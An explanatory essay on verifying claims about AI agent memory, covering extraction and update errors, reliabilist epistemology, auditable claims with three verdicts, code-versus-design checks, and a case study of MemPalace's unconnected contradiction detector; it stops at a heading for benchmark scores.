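# Verifying claims about AI agent memory from code, design documents and run traces

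## What does it mean for an agent's memory to produce reliable knowledge?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal over many steps. The model picks an action, such as a web search, a file edit or an email, and the surrounding software, called the harness, carries it out and returns the result. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and in most deployed agents those weights don't change between tasks. So an agent that needs on Friday what a user told it on Monday must store that information elsewhere, usually as text in files or a database. The agent's memory subsystem writes, stores, merges, retrieves and deletes this information. Each stored item, called an entry, is a fact, a summary, a lesson or a record of a past task.

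Developers say that memory subsystems let their agents remember, learn from experience, correct themselves or keep only verified facts. Some of these claims are about the software, while others are about whether what it stores is true. In *Knowledge Cards*, Ferreira (2026) separates data (raw records) and information (data in context) from knowledge, which is information that somebody has validated and made fit to act on. Better retrieval makes content easier to find but no more authoritative. Ferreira works for a company and proposes her own format for validated knowledge, but the distinction does not depend on that format. Few memory subsystems make this distinction. In *Position*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), who argue that humans should validate what AI systems learn, observe that memory entries do not separate validated claims from speculative ones, and that a stored error persists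 and spreads.

### One fact, from observation to deletion

The survey *Learning to Remember* (2026) divides agent memory into five recurring operations: construction, management, retrieval, consolidation with forgetting, and evaluation with governance. A finer division is more useful for checking claims, because a fact can go wrong at nine separate points.

Suppose a company runs a coding agent, and on 3 March an engineer writes to it that the payments service has moved from a MySQL database to a PostgreSQL one in staging (the test copy of the service), and that production (the live copy) will follow in April. The harness passes this message to the model as an observation. The observation may already be wrong, since the engineer may have confused two services. No later step checks the actual databases unless someone builds one that does.

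Next, in extraction, a model condenses the message into a candidate entry. It might produce "Payments uses PostgreSQL", which drops the restriction to staging. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *HaluMem*, measured such errors using long synthetic conversations in which they had marked every fact worth storing. In one example, a user reports a new fascination with parrots and second thoughts about an earlier dislike of them, but the system stores "Dislikes parrots". In another, the assistant wrongly recalls a friend called Mark and the user names Joseph instead, but the entry keeps Mark. On the shorter of two datasets, the five system configurations that exposed their entries captured between 15 and 74 percent of the facts they should have stored, and the accuracy of what they stored ranged from 32 to 62 percent. The systems date from late 2025, and the model GPT-4o judged the results. Several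 of the paper's authors also work for MemTensor, the company behind MemOS, which had the highest capture rate, so the ranking of the systems is less trustworthy than the size of the errors.

Code then writes the entry to the store. A write can fail silently, save the entry under the wrong project or skip the checks that other writes go through. *Memory-Skill Isomorphism* (2026) describes an audit of one deployment that had four paths to storage, only one of which reached the common ledger meant to govern all four.

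The memory subsystem later consolidates its entries by merging, summarising, strengthening or weakening them. For example, a model might combine "Payments uses PostgreSQL" with a similar entry about the orders service to produce "All services use PostgreSQL", which nobody told the agent. Repeated consolidation makes this problem worse. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that many designs rewrite memory after every interaction on the assumption that rewriting does no harm, and that its results contradict this assumption. On a stream of ARC-AGI puzzles (small grids whose hidden rule the solver must infer), agents free to retain, delete or consolidate kept their raw episodes by default and outperformed agents that had to consolidate.

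In May a developer asks the agent for a script that refunds a batch of customers. The subsystem must now retrieve the database entry, even though the request may not contain the word "database". Many systems rank entries by their similarity to the request. *MemDerive* (2026) identifies a structural weakness in this approach when an answer follows from several records together, because each record may share few words with the question, none matters alone, and there may be more of them than any fixed retrieval limit allows. The next step is injection, in which the harness places the retrieved entries in the text that the model reads before it answers or acts. A length limit can cut an entry off, or the harness can insert an entry without its date and source, so that a note from March reads like a current fact.

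A memory entry may reach the agent intact and still have no effect on its work. *MemoSync* (2026), a tool for people who work with coding agents, gives each injected item one of four labels after a turn: the agent violated it, it shaped the work, it did not apply, or it had no visible effect. In the tool's demonstration, the agent charges a test order with an amount of 12.5, and the audit marks a stored item as violated. After the user corrects it, the agent works in whole cents. The labels come either from a model that reviews the exchange or from the agent's own citations, so they are judgements that can be wrong.

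In June the company moves payments to a third database, so the entry needs an update. Chen and colleagues found that systems fail at this step mostly by missing updates. On the shorter dataset, the systems missed between 37 and 94 percent of the updates they should have made, while wrong updates stayed below 2 percent. The low rate of wrong updates is weak evidence that the systems revise carefully, because they had extracted few of the old values that they could have revised wrongly. *LEDGER* (2026) describes an explicit design for updates. It files each value under an entity and an attribute, such as the payments service and its database, and records the interval during which the value is valid. A newer value from a source at least as trusted closes the old interval and opens a new one, so the store still shows which database was in use in May.

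Deletion is the last step, and consolidation complicates it. Suppose the engineer asks the agent to forget the March message. Removing the entry "Payments uses PostgreSQL" leaves "All services use PostgreSQL" in place, unless the subsystem has recorded that the second entry came from the first. *LEDGER* keeps a marker showing that an item was deleted, but not the item's value.

Chen and colleagues write the chain as nested functions. With D for the dialogue, E for extraction, U for updating, R for retrieval, A for the answering model and q for a question,

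memory = U(E(D)), and answer = A(R(memory, q), q).

Writing the process as a chain of functions shows why a test of final answers does little to locate a fault. Any function in the chain could cause a wrong answer. The answer can also be right when one of them has failed, because the model may have found the database in the project's configuration files without using its memory.

### Five claims that "reliable memory" runs together

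A developer who calls a memory reliable may mean that the mechanism exists, that it ran, that evidence supports the memory's entries, that the entries are true now, or that the agent acts on them. None of these guarantees the one after it.

A function that compares each new entry with older ones can stay in the code for a year without running because nobody enabled it. Users would have no way to notice, so they can accept a claim about the agent's memory even if the mechanism behind it never ran. For this reason, *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), an audit of an AI companion, compares the companion's descriptions of itself with its users' judgements, its write logs and its source code.

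An entry can also be unsupported even though the system ran without error. The system that stored "Dislikes parrots" completed its extraction step and wrote an entry, and a log of the operation would show nothing wrong. An entry is supported only if there is evidence that justifies its full content. The engineer's message justifies only "Payments uses PostgreSQL in staging". *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) notes that an entry can look unsupported just because the writer attached too few citations, even though the earlier history contains everything needed to justify it.

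A memory entry can be supported by its source and no longer be true, because the facts may have changed since it was written. *TRACE* (2026) notes that a genuine booking confirmation remains traceable after somebody cancels the booking. The entry "flight booked for Tuesday" would then be false but still have a good source. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) describes staleness as a property of the pair formed by an entry's content and the current record, so an entry can become stale while the link to its origin stays correct. An entry can also be false from the start. If the engineer was mistaken on 3 March, an accurate copy of the message was never true, and tracing it back to the engineer would only confirm who made the mistake.

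An agent can also fail to use true entries. The agent in the *MemoSync* demonstration was shown a stored item but did not follow it. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) tests for this across four agent designs and ten models by altering stored experience and checking whether behaviour changes.

Establishing the last of the five claims does not establish the others. For example, "Payments uses PostgreSQL" was false of production in March. It became true in April if the migration went to plan, but the only evidence for it was a message announcing an intention. An agent that relied on it then would have acted on a belief that was true only by luck.

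### Reliability in epistemology

Luck of this sort is one reason epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, ask how a belief came about. Alvin Goldman gave the standard account in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). On his view, whether a belief is justified depends on how reliable the process that caused it is, meaning how far it tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Ordinary perception and good reasoning are reliable in this sense, unlike guesswork and wishful thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes the required share of true beliefs as vague but well above one half. A reliable process can therefore still produce a false belief, so one false entry refutes the claim that a memory keeps only true facts but not the claim that it is reliable.

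Reliability is a property of a type of process, because a single event has no success rate. Goldman saw that a type described narrowly enough has only one instance, which makes it either completely reliable or completely unreliable. Anyone who advertises a memory as 95 percent accurate can likewise choose how broadly to describe the process. The figure could refer to names that one model version extracted from short English chats, or to everything the agent has written since its release, and accuracy might differ greatly between the two.

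Goldman adjusted the definition of reliability to fit memory. His example is a process that takes in the belief that Lincoln was born in 1809 and returns the same belief years later. If that belief had been false, even an excellent memory would return a falsehood, and it would be odd to blame the memory. He therefore called a process conditionally reliable when a sufficient proportion of its outputs are true given that its inputs are true. On this account, a remembered belief is justified if the process is conditionally reliable and the original belief was justified. Jackson's short summary, "garbage in, garbage out", is quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory*.

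The probability that a memory entry is true is the sum of two probabilities: that the input was true and the subsystem preserved it, and that the input was false and the subsystem corrected it.

P(entry true) = P(input true) × P(preserved) + P(input false) × P(corrected)

Here P(preserved) is the chance of a true entry given a true input, which is Goldman's conditional reliability, and P(corrected) is the chance of a true entry given a false one. Suppose that 90 percent of inputs are true, that the subsystem preserves 95 percent of the true ones, and that it happens to put right 2 percent of the false ones. Then

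0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.855 + 0.002 = 0.857.

The numbers are illustrative, but they show where improvement can come from. A store that copies everything perfectly has P(preserved) = 1 and P(corrected) = 0, so it yields 0.9, the same as the share of inputs that were true. If 99 percent of the inputs were true, the original store would yield about 0.941. Raising P(corrected) requires information from outside the entry, such as a second source or a fresh look at the database. *LEDGER* provides for this in a limited way by keeping some values unconfirmed, and out of retrieval, until a trusted source states them.

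When consolidation is repeated, each pass takes the previous pass's output as input. If every pass had the same rates as above, the share of true entries would fall from 0.9 to 0.857 after one pass and to about 0.71 after five. Real passes will not have constant rates, and a step that rereads the original messages each time does not build on earlier errors. Still, when a subsystem rewrites its memory every night, errors can accumulate substantially even at 95 percent preservation per pass.

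The formula counts only entries that exist, so a subsystem that stored one true fact a year would score 1, however much it had missed. It also treats each entry as derived from a single input. "All services use PostgreSQL" is derived from two, and both could be true while the generalisation is false, so someone has to assess the inference as well as the copying. Human memory raises a similar issue, because psychologists now mostly regard it as constructive, meaning that remembering an event generates new content. According to the encyclopedia, this does not generally make memory less accurate, but philosophers disagree about whether such a process can create justification or at best preserve it.

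Goldman's account also allows a belief to remain justified after the believer has forgotten all the evidence for it and could no longer defend it. An auditor cannot accept the equivalent for an agent's memory. An entry with no recorded origin might be the product of an excellent process, but an outsider cannot tell it from an invention. Storage can also lose a reason for doubt, as when "production follows in April, if the tests pass" is saved without its last clause. Some philosophers hold that a person who has forgotten a reason for doubt may then believe with justification, while Goldman and Jackson deny it. Whichever view is right about people, dropping a caveat from a database adds no evidence for the claim that remains. An auditor therefore needs a record of an entry's history to check it.

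### Documents, code and traces

An outsider can inspect three kinds of evidence: design documents, which record what the developers intended; source code and configuration, which show what can happen; and run traces, which log the model calls, tool calls and memory operations that took place. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) stresses that a configuration can show what an agent could do, but only the record of a run shows what it did. Zhao also sorts records by when they exist (before, during or after a run) and by who writes them, because trust in a record depends on its writer.

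In the payments case, a design document might state that a new value always replaces an old one. The code would show the branch that performs the replacement and any path that bypasses it. A trace from June would show whether the replacement happened, which entry it changed, and what text the model then received. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes a full record as containing each entry's origin, its transformations and revisions, the conditions under which it holds, and its later effects. Even a full record would not establish that the entry is true now, so someone must also check which database production uses today.

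Outsiders rarely have equal access to all of this. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) examined 24 runnable systems that carry out scientific research and found that 83 percent had released code, while 38 percent had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Many of these systems are academic, and commercial products with a memory feature may well publish less of either.

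## How is a claim about memory made checkable?

"Our agent's memory is reliable" is too vague for an outsider to check, however much code and however many traces the developer releases. Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things: the policy that the agent must meet, including its version; the actions and period covered; the records needed to decide whether the claim holds, which the auditor must be able to obtain from named writers; and the rule for reaching a verdict from those records. All four must be fixed before anyone reads the evidence, because an auditor who has already seen the log could interpret a loose term like "contradiction" to fit it.

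In Zhao's example, a firm says that a person approves every external email its document agent sends, but gives no period, policy version or record. The auditable version is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm between 1 and 31 March 2026 met version 3 of a policy called P-7. Under P-7, a signed-in person must first approve a permission that names the recipient and contains the attachment's hash, a fingerprint that changes if the file does. This claim is narrower than the firm's statement because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets one approval cover a batch of documents for the same recipient. Most advertised claims will become narrower in the same way when they are made auditable, so a reader of an audit should compare the claim the auditor checked with the one the developer advertised.

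### What the definition takes from assurance work

Accountants check statements about matters other than financial accounts, such as sustainability reports or compliance with a law. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets the rules for these checks, and Zhao adapts the definition from its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). Before accepting such work, a practitioner must determine whether the criteria are suitable and whether the necessary evidence is likely to be available. Suitable criteria are, among other things, reliable, meaning that different practitioners who apply them in similar circumstances would reach reasonably consistent results. Vague descriptions of expectations are not suitable, which rules out a policy such as "the memory keeps what matters". In Zhao's version, the policy serves as the criteria, the actions and period are the subject matter, and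 the records are the evidence.

The requirement to name each record's writer also has a precedent in IAASB guidance, which treats evidence as generally more reliable when it comes from outside the organisation under examination, or when the practitioner obtains it directly instead of asking about it. Under that guidance, written assurances from the organisation are necessary, but they cannot replace other evidence that the practitioner could reasonably expect to find. By the same standard, an auditor can use a developer's statement that its memory verifies every fact to decide what to check, but not as proof that the statement is true.

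Zhao leaves out sampling, auditor independence and materiality, which are all parts of professional practice. An error is material if it is large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the report. In the IAASB's example, an organisation complies with nine provisions of a law and breaks a tenth, and the practitioner has to judge how much the breach matters. Zhao's rule doesn't allow for that judgement. An agent that skipped its check on a trivial entry nobody ever retrieved gets the same verdict as one that skipped it on a bank account number. An audit of a memory should therefore describe each violation as well as give a verdict.

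### Three verdicts

Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every action in scope met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that at least one authentic action in scope violated the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope and each of those actions conforms. Otherwise it is unresolved (Zhao writes "undecidable"), and the auditor names the missing record.

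These conditions are unequal because of the logic of "every". Write the claim as

for every action a in S, P(a),

where S is the set of all actions in scope and P(a) means that the action met the policy. A single action for which P(a) is false refutes this. To establish it, an auditor needs P(a) for each known action and also a reason to think that the known actions are all of S. A thousand correct writes to a memory do not establish the claim if the agent could have made one more that nobody recorded.

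When a violation consists of something missing, such as a permission, showing it requires a complete log. In Zhao's case, the mail gateway logged the delivery of an email, but the permission server's log held no permission for it. A click of approval recorded in the agent's chat interface did not count, because P-7 requires a permission from the server. The email contradicts the March claim only if the server's log is complete for the period in which somebody could have granted the permission. For another email, a storage migration had destroyed the relevant hour of that log, so the verdict is unresolved. Zhao would report the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

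Zhao's same-records lemma shows why some cases must stay unresolved. Suppose two possible histories of June would leave exactly the same records. In one, every new memory entry went through a check. In the other, one entry skipped the check and the log omitted the event. A decision rule that uses only these records must give the same verdict for both histories. "Supported" would be wrong in the second and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a rule that never gives a false verdict has to return "unresolved". Adding log entries of the same kind or signing the log doesn't help if the omission could still have happened.

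A missing field can have the same effect as a missing event. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the framework that Zhao extends, proves this for rules that a program can check against a log. If a rule needs a certain field and no relevant log entry contains it, the rule is undecidable from that log. The proof is that a decision needs all the required fields, and combining entries that all lack one of them cannot supply it. For example, if a memory log records the text and time of each entry but not the source the software checked it against, the claim "every entry was checked against its source" cannot be resolved from the log, however many entries it contains. A developer could find the missing field before the agent runs by comparing the log format with the rule.

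One objection is that the lemma sets an impossible standard, since a far-fetched history blocks support as effectively as a likely one. Professional auditors do not work this way. According to IAASB guidance, evidence will ordinarily be "persuasive rather than conclusive", and practitioners aim to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptable level. Zhao's proofs also assume that independent writers accurately record what passes through them, that the audited party cannot alter those records, and that it may omit actions from its own log but never invents one. An auditor has to justify these assumptions in each case. Still, the strict standard suits claims that contain "every", "only" or "never", because the developer chose those words. A developer who cannot rule out an unlogged write can claim a rate instead.

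Marking claims "unresolved" could also benefit developers who keep poor records. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the evidence to settle a claim. A buyer can still treat an unresolved claim as a reason not to rely on the feature, though it doesn't prove that the feature fails.

### A constructed claim about contradictions and verified facts

The product, policies and records in this example are invented. A company sells the coding agent from the payments example and claims that "our agent's memory detects contradictions and keeps only verified facts". The customer runs the agent on its own servers.

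That sentence contains several claims: the software has a contradiction check, the check runs on new entries, it catches the contradictions that occur, and every fact the agent can retrieve has passed verification. Most buyers would also take the sentence to mean that the agent makes fewer mistakes as a result.

Claims that use the terms "contradiction" and "verified" can be checked only once those terms are defined. Here, two memory entries contradict each other if they give different values for the same attribute of the same entity in the same environment, over overlapping periods, and the attribute can have only one value at a time. For example, "Payments uses MySQL in production" and "Payments uses PostgreSQL in staging" do not contradict each other, because they describe different environments. A program can apply this definition to stored fields without interpreting prose.

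"Verified" is harder to define, because it could mean that a model found the entry faithful to the conversation, that a person confirmed it, or that it matched an outside source. An entry that faithfully records a mistaken message would pass the first check and fail the last. Suppose the policy adopts the last meaning and names the customer's configuration service, which holds the current settings of each service, as the outside source. "Keeps" here means "makes available for retrieval", so the memory subsystem may hold unverified entries in quarantine.

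The worksheet below follows the form that Zhao fills in for the email claim and covers two of the sub-claims.

| Field | "Detects contradictions" | "Keeps only verified facts" |
|---|---|---|
| Auditable claim | The software flagged every contradictory pair within a minute of the later entry becoming retrievable | Every entry passed verification before it became retrievable |
| Policy and version | Memory policy M-4, version 2: the definition of contradiction above | Memory policy M-4, version 2: in the preceding hour, the configuration service returned the value in the entry, in answer to a lookup that carried a hash of the entry's text |
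| Scope | Knowledge component of one customer's agent, 1–30 June 2026; attributes with one value at a time | Same component and dates; facts about service configuration, including those written by consolidation |
| Records and writers | Change log of the memory database, where the software must also store its flags (written by the database, which the customer's platform team runs) | The same change log; lookup log (written by the configuration service, which the customer's infrastructure team runs) |
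| Decision rule | Contradicted if the change log contains such a pair and, being complete for the period, no timely flag; supported if the log is complete and every pair has a timely flag; otherwise unresolved | Contradicted if an entry became retrievable and the lookup log, complete for the preceding hour, contains no matching lookup; supported if the change log is complete and every entry has a match; otherwise unresolved |
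| Out of reach | Contradictions that the stored fields do not express | Whether the configuration service was right; whether the entry stayed true afterwards |

The database and the configuration service are outside the harness and keep their own logs of the run, which the developer doesn't write. These logs cover every retrievable entry only if each one has to pass through that database. An auditor would need the source code and the deployment's settings to rule out another store. This is a real concern because *Memory-Skill Isomorphism* describes a deployment with four paths to storage.

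On 3 June, the configuration service returned PostgreSQL for the orders service at 10:01, and the entry "Orders uses PostgreSQL in production" became retrievable at 10:02, so this entry conforms to the policy. On the night of 9 June, consolidation wrote "All services use PostgreSQL" and made it retrievable. The lookup log is complete for that night and contains no lookup with the entry's hash, so this entry contradicts the claim about verified facts. This is true even if all the services did use PostgreSQL, because the policy required a check and the check did not happen.

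A disk failure destroyed the part of the lookup log relevant to a third entry, written on 17 June. The harness's own log marks the entry as "verified", but the harness could have written that mark with or without a lookup, so the verdict on this entry is unresolved.

The developer might reply that it never meant the claim to cover entries written by consolidation. That doesn't change the June result, because the worksheet put those entries in scope before anyone read the logs. The developer can, however, publish a narrower claim and have an auditor test it on July's records. Similarly, under ISAE 3000, a practitioner may agree to change the terms of an engagement only with reasonable justification, and may not disregard evidence obtained before the change.

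The claim about contradictions can have a different result on the same store. The auditor groups the entries by entity, environment and attribute, lists the pairs with different values and overlapping periods, and looks for a flag on each. If every pair is flagged, the claim is supported. The store may also hold "Payments uses MySQL in production" and "All services use PostgreSQL", which a reader would call a contradiction. The definition excludes this pair because the two entries name different entities. A wider definition would include it, but the auditor would then need a model or a person to interpret what entries imply, and would have to defend those judgements.

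### Existence, universal, rate and causal claims

Unlike a universal claim, the claim that a contradiction check exists can be supported by a single example, either the function in the released source code or one authentic record of it flagging a pair. Refuting the claim requires searching the whole code base and any outside service that the agent calls. However, evidence that the check exists establishes little else. Nian and colleagues note that inspecting code and configuration before deployment can reveal likely gaps, such as an action that nothing logs, but cannot certify what happens in an actual run.

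A rate claim, such as "at least 99 percent of retrievable entries passed verification", tolerates exceptions and allows sampling. If 1 percent of the entries had skipped verification, a random sample of 300 from a large store would contain none of them with probability

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05.

A clean sample of that size is therefore good evidence that fewer than about 1 percent of entries are unverified, but poor evidence for "only verified facts". If exactly one of 10,000 entries had skipped the check, a sample of 300 would miss it 97 percent of the time. The sample also has to come from a complete list of entries, which the harness's log may not be, since it leaves out any entries the harness failed to record.

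Detection rates also need a baseline, because a useless check that flags every new entry would catch every contradiction. Zhao illustrates this with a benchmark from the same research group, which tests methods for spotting agents whose configuration grants more privileges than their task needs. It uses F1, a score from 0 to 1 that both misses and false alarms lower. Over 1,187 configurations from six sources, a combination of five rules scored 0.654, while flagging everything scored 0.601. The combined rules ranged from 0.411 to 0.961 across sources, and on two sources they did slightly worse than flagging everything. On the source where they scored highest, a rule that read only the order of the declarations scored 1.000, which suggests that the high score reflected how the data was assembled. A developer who reports a single detection rate for a memory should likewise give the results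 for each data source next to those of a trivial method.

A causal claim, such as "contradiction detection reduces the agent's mistakes", needs a comparison that records of ordinary use seldom provide. Suppose a trace shows that the agent retrieved a corrected entry and then wrote a working script. An agent that would have written the same script without the entry could leave the same trace, so the trace can't establish that the entry made a difference. To test the claim, auditors usually intervene by running the same tasks with contradiction detection switched on and off. They keep the model version and starting memory the same, and repeat each task enough times to separate the effect of detection from the model's normal variation.

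### Where record checks stop

Zhao constructed the email case for teaching and did not run an agent for it. The method is also untested. Zhao describes a suitable test, in which researchers would plant known violations in complete records, delete fields or whole logs, and count how often auditors reach the correct verdict, including "undecidable". The proofs show what follows from the assumptions, but without such a test nobody knows how consistently different auditors would fill in the worksheet or how long it would take them. The work by Nian and colleagues has a similar gap, because they tested separate mechanisms with tools they built and did not completely audit one deployed system.

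A more basic limit is that both works deal mainly with structural policies, which are rules a program can check against recorded fields. Nian and colleagues give "the agent should not disclose information that could identify the customer" as an example of a semantic policy, which depends on what a text means. They leave open which semantic policies anyone could ever check from a record. The problem predates language models. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011) treats each basic statement about a log as true, false or unknown, and lists subjective predicates among the things a log may hold no information about.

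Whether the evidence justifies an entry's full content is also a semantic question. The constructed policy avoided that question by requiring a lookup that returned the same value, which works for a database setting. It would not work for "the customer prefers cautious changes", because no service stores the right answer. A developer could require a named reviewer to approve such entries and log each approval. An auditor could then check that the reviewer approved every entry, but could not tell from the log whether the reviewer had read the evidence or judged it correctly.

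## What can design documents and source code show?

The worksheet for the payments agent was written on the assumption that the product contains a contradiction check and a verification step. An outsider with the design documents and source code can test this assumption before collecting any logs, and sometimes the logs turn out to be unnecessary. For example, if nothing in the program connects saving an entry to the contradiction check, the check cannot run on new entries.

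### Comparing the documents with the code

An auditor starts with the README (the introductory page of a code repository), the documentation, the release notes and any design papers, and lists each claim about memory separately. Each entry should include the version and date of the page it came from, and whether the feature is planned ("the agent will detect contradictions") or existing ("the agent detects contradictions"). The most useful entries name two parts of the software and the connection between them.

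Suppose the design document of the invented coding agent contains this sentence: "Before saving a fact, the memory compares it with stored facts and quarantines any conflict." It yields four commitments: saving runs a check, the check reads the store, the check sends conflicts to quarantine, and saving writes to the store. The code, also invented, is ten lines long:

```python
def find_contradiction(new, store):
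    for old in store.entries():
        same_slot = old.key == new.key and old.overlaps(new)
        if same_slot and old.value != new.value:
            return old
    return None

def save_entry(new, store):
    store.write(new)
    return "saved"
```

Here `key` stands for the entity, environment and attribute together, and `overlaps` compares the periods for which two entries hold. Given "Payments uses MySQL in production" and "Payments uses PostgreSQL in production" for the same month, the detector correctly returns the older entry. But `save_entry` writes every new entry without calling the detector.

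Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan (1995), in *Software Reflexion Models*, gave a systematic way to find such gaps. An engineer draws the system as a few components with links between them, uses a tool to extract the actual links from the source code (such as which function calls which), and writes a mapping from pieces of code to components. If H is the set of links in the drawing and C is the set of links in the code after the mapping, then

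convergences = H ∩ C, divergences = C \ H, absences = H \ C.

A link is a convergence if it appears in both the engineer's drawing of expected links and the code, a divergence if it appears only in the code, and an absence if it appears only in the drawing. For the coding agent, the drawing comes from the four commitments. In this example, another file also contains a consolidation function that writes to the store, and the design document never mentions that function.

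| Link | Document | Code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving → contradiction check | Yes | No | Absence |
| Contradiction check → store | Yes | Yes | Convergence |
| Contradiction check → quarantine | Yes | No | Absence |
| Saving → store | Yes | Yes | Convergence |
| Consolidation → store | No | Yes | Divergence |

The divergence matters as much as the absences, because consolidation will still write unchecked entries even if the developers add the missing call to `save_entry`.

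These results depend on the mapping. If the engineer maps the whole file to a single component called "memory", the comparison won't show the missing call, because that call would be inside the component. Murphy and her colleagues therefore expected engineers to refine the drawing and the mapping over several rounds.

An agent's harness often offers functions as tools that the model can call during a run. No line of code calls these functions by name, so a list of the calls in the code makes them look unused even if they run every day. The auditor therefore has to treat the tool list and the prompts as part of the source code. A language model can speed up the search, and researchers have already audited sixteen agent frameworks with a model's help. But somebody still has to check the code behind each discrepancy the model reports, and a short list is weak evidence that there are no others.

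### Following one mechanism through the code

After finding a suspicious or reassuring link in the comparison, the auditor traces that mechanism through the code in a fixed order, because each step is pointless if the one before it fails.

Checking a claim against source code begins with identifying the commit, an exact saved state of the repository identified by a hash. Findings can quickly go out of date. The *Changelog* (2026) for MemPalace, an open-source memory system for AI agents that appeared in April 2026, lists six releases between 9 and 23 April. In *Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory*, Dey and Viradecha (2026) analysed the earliest of these, version 3.1.0. But their list of its components includes a module from the storage-backend layer, which by their own account first shipped in version 3.2.0, so a reader who wants to repeat their work can't be sure which files to open.

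The auditor then matches the commit to what the customer runs by comparing the installed files with files built from the commit and recording the settings and the versions of other packages. In MemPalace 3.3.2, the plugin's configuration named a command that the installer did not create, so every fresh installation pointed at a missing program, regardless of the quality of the program's code.

The auditor next looks for the mechanism itself. Searching by what the mechanism must do is safer than searching by name, because a function called `validate` may only confirm that a field isn't empty, and the function that compares facts may be called `reconcile`. For a contradiction check, the auditor looks for code that reads at least one older entry and compares it with the new one.

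The auditor then searches for call sites, the places where other code uses the function. For `find_contradiction`, the search returns nothing. The search should start from every path that writes entries and cover imports, tool lists and configuration files as well as direct calls. A call from a test does not count, because tests exercise a function whether or not the product uses it. A test may also never run. In version 3.3.1, MemPalace moved a test of its language support to a different directory so that the test runner would find it.

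If the developers now add a call, the auditor has to check whether its trigger condition can ever be met. If `key` also contained the source message's ID, two entries from different messages would never share a key, and the comparison would fail for every real contradiction. An audit of a deployed agent called Lita found a merge test that could never succeed. The quickest way to catch this problem is to run the code on a pair of entries that should trigger the check.

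Defaults and flags come next. A working check may depend on a setting that is off unless the customer turns it on, and outside packages bring defaults with them. MemPalace normally keeps its text in ChromaDB, a database that represents each text as a vector (a list of numbers) and finds texts whose vectors lie close together. Until version 3.3.0 MemPalace did not specify how to measure closeness, so ChromaDB used Euclidean distance instead of the intended cosine similarity. Dey and Viradecha note that the order of the search results was the same either way, since the vectors all have length 1. For two such vectors a and b,

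‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b),

so the nearest text by one measure is also the nearest by the other. The scores differ, however. Two texts with a cosine of 0.8 have a cosine distance of 0.2 but a squared Euclidean distance of 0.4. A check that treated everything below 0.3 as a possible duplicate would catch the pair under one setting and miss it under the other.

Advertised numbers can also describe something other than the default. According to MemPalace's early README, an agent loads about 170 tokens (pieces of words) at the start of a session. *Appendix D*, an unsigned chapter of an online book about MemPalace's code, finds that the default start-up assembles a longer text and that 170 is more of a target. Dey and Viradecha repeat the figure of 170, although the two layers marked as always loaded in their own table total 600 to 900 tokens.

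Finally, something has to act on the result. The developers of the coding agent might repair `save_entry` like this:

```python
def save_entry(new, store):
    if settings.check_facts:
        find_contradiction(new, store)
    store.write(new)
```

The function is now called from other code, and the condition that triggers it can be met. When `check_facts` is on, the function will find contradictions, but `save_entry` ignores the result and writes the entry anyway. MemPalace had a harmless version of this fault. Its set-up command asked users to confirm a list of people and projects, but until version 3.3.3 the code that files new text did not read the list.

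A failure at any of these steps contradicts the claim that the mechanism protects the store, for that commit and those settings. Passing them all shows that the software can detect and quarantine a contradiction, but not how often it does so in use.

### MemPalace in April 2026

The actress Milla Jovovich and her collaborator Ben Sigman released MemPalace in early April, and by 19 April it had more than 47,900 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub. It is named after an old technique for remembering things by imagining them in the rooms of a building. The software keeps text in "drawers", which it files under wings for people or projects and rooms for topics. Dey and Viradecha found that all the drawers are stored in one flat database collection, and that the wings and rooms are labels a search can filter by.

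#### The contradiction detector

MemPalace also has a knowledge graph, a table of facts such as who works on which project, with start and end dates. The launch README implied that the graph's operations detected contradictions. On 7 April, in a note kept in MemPalace's *History, Corrections, and Public Notices* (2026), Jovovich and Sigman conceded that the operations did not. `fact_checker.py` existed as a separate utility, but nobody had connected it to the graph. The ten lines above have the same fault. The admission went against the developers' interest, so it is better evidence than their advertising.

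Dey and Viradecha are harsher, writing that version 3.1.0 had no genuine contradiction detection and only removed exact duplicates. In the text store, each drawer gets an identifier made from its wing, its room and the first twelve characters of a hash of its content, so the same text filed twice in the same room gets the same identifier. "Max loves chess" and "Max hates chess" have different hashes, so the store keeps both. It would also keep two copies of "Max loves chess" if only one ended with a full stop.

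The two accounts don't fully agree. The developers wrote on 7 April that the checker existed, but Dey and Viradecha found none in a version dated 9 April. The MemPalace changelog lists an "offline fact checker" as a new feature of version 3.3.0 on 13 April. The April feature may have replaced a narrower script, or the earlier file may have been somewhere Dey and Viradecha did not look. Anyone with the repository's history could settle this by searching for the file at each commit. Either way, the knowledge graph did not check new facts for contradictions when the README implied that it did.

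In the note of 7 April the developers promised to connect the checker to the graph "so the contradiction detection claim becomes true", but it is less clear whether they did. The changelog up to version 3.3.3 of 23 April records the new checker but no such connection. MemPalace's *Contradiction Detection*, an undated page on a host that the project does not list as official, says that the feature is planned and that neither the command line nor the server for AI agents offers a complete tool for it. On the same host, MemPalace's *Knowledge Graph* lists five tools that let an agent query, add and end facts, show a timeline and get an overview, but none that looks for conflicts. An agent that learns of Kai's move to a new project has to end the old fact itself.

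By 28 April, the developers had removed the claim that MemPalace detects contradictions from its README, and the claim was still absent from the June README. This evidence does not show whether they also fixed the software. Searching the current commit for callers of the fact checker would answer that.

#### The benchmark scores

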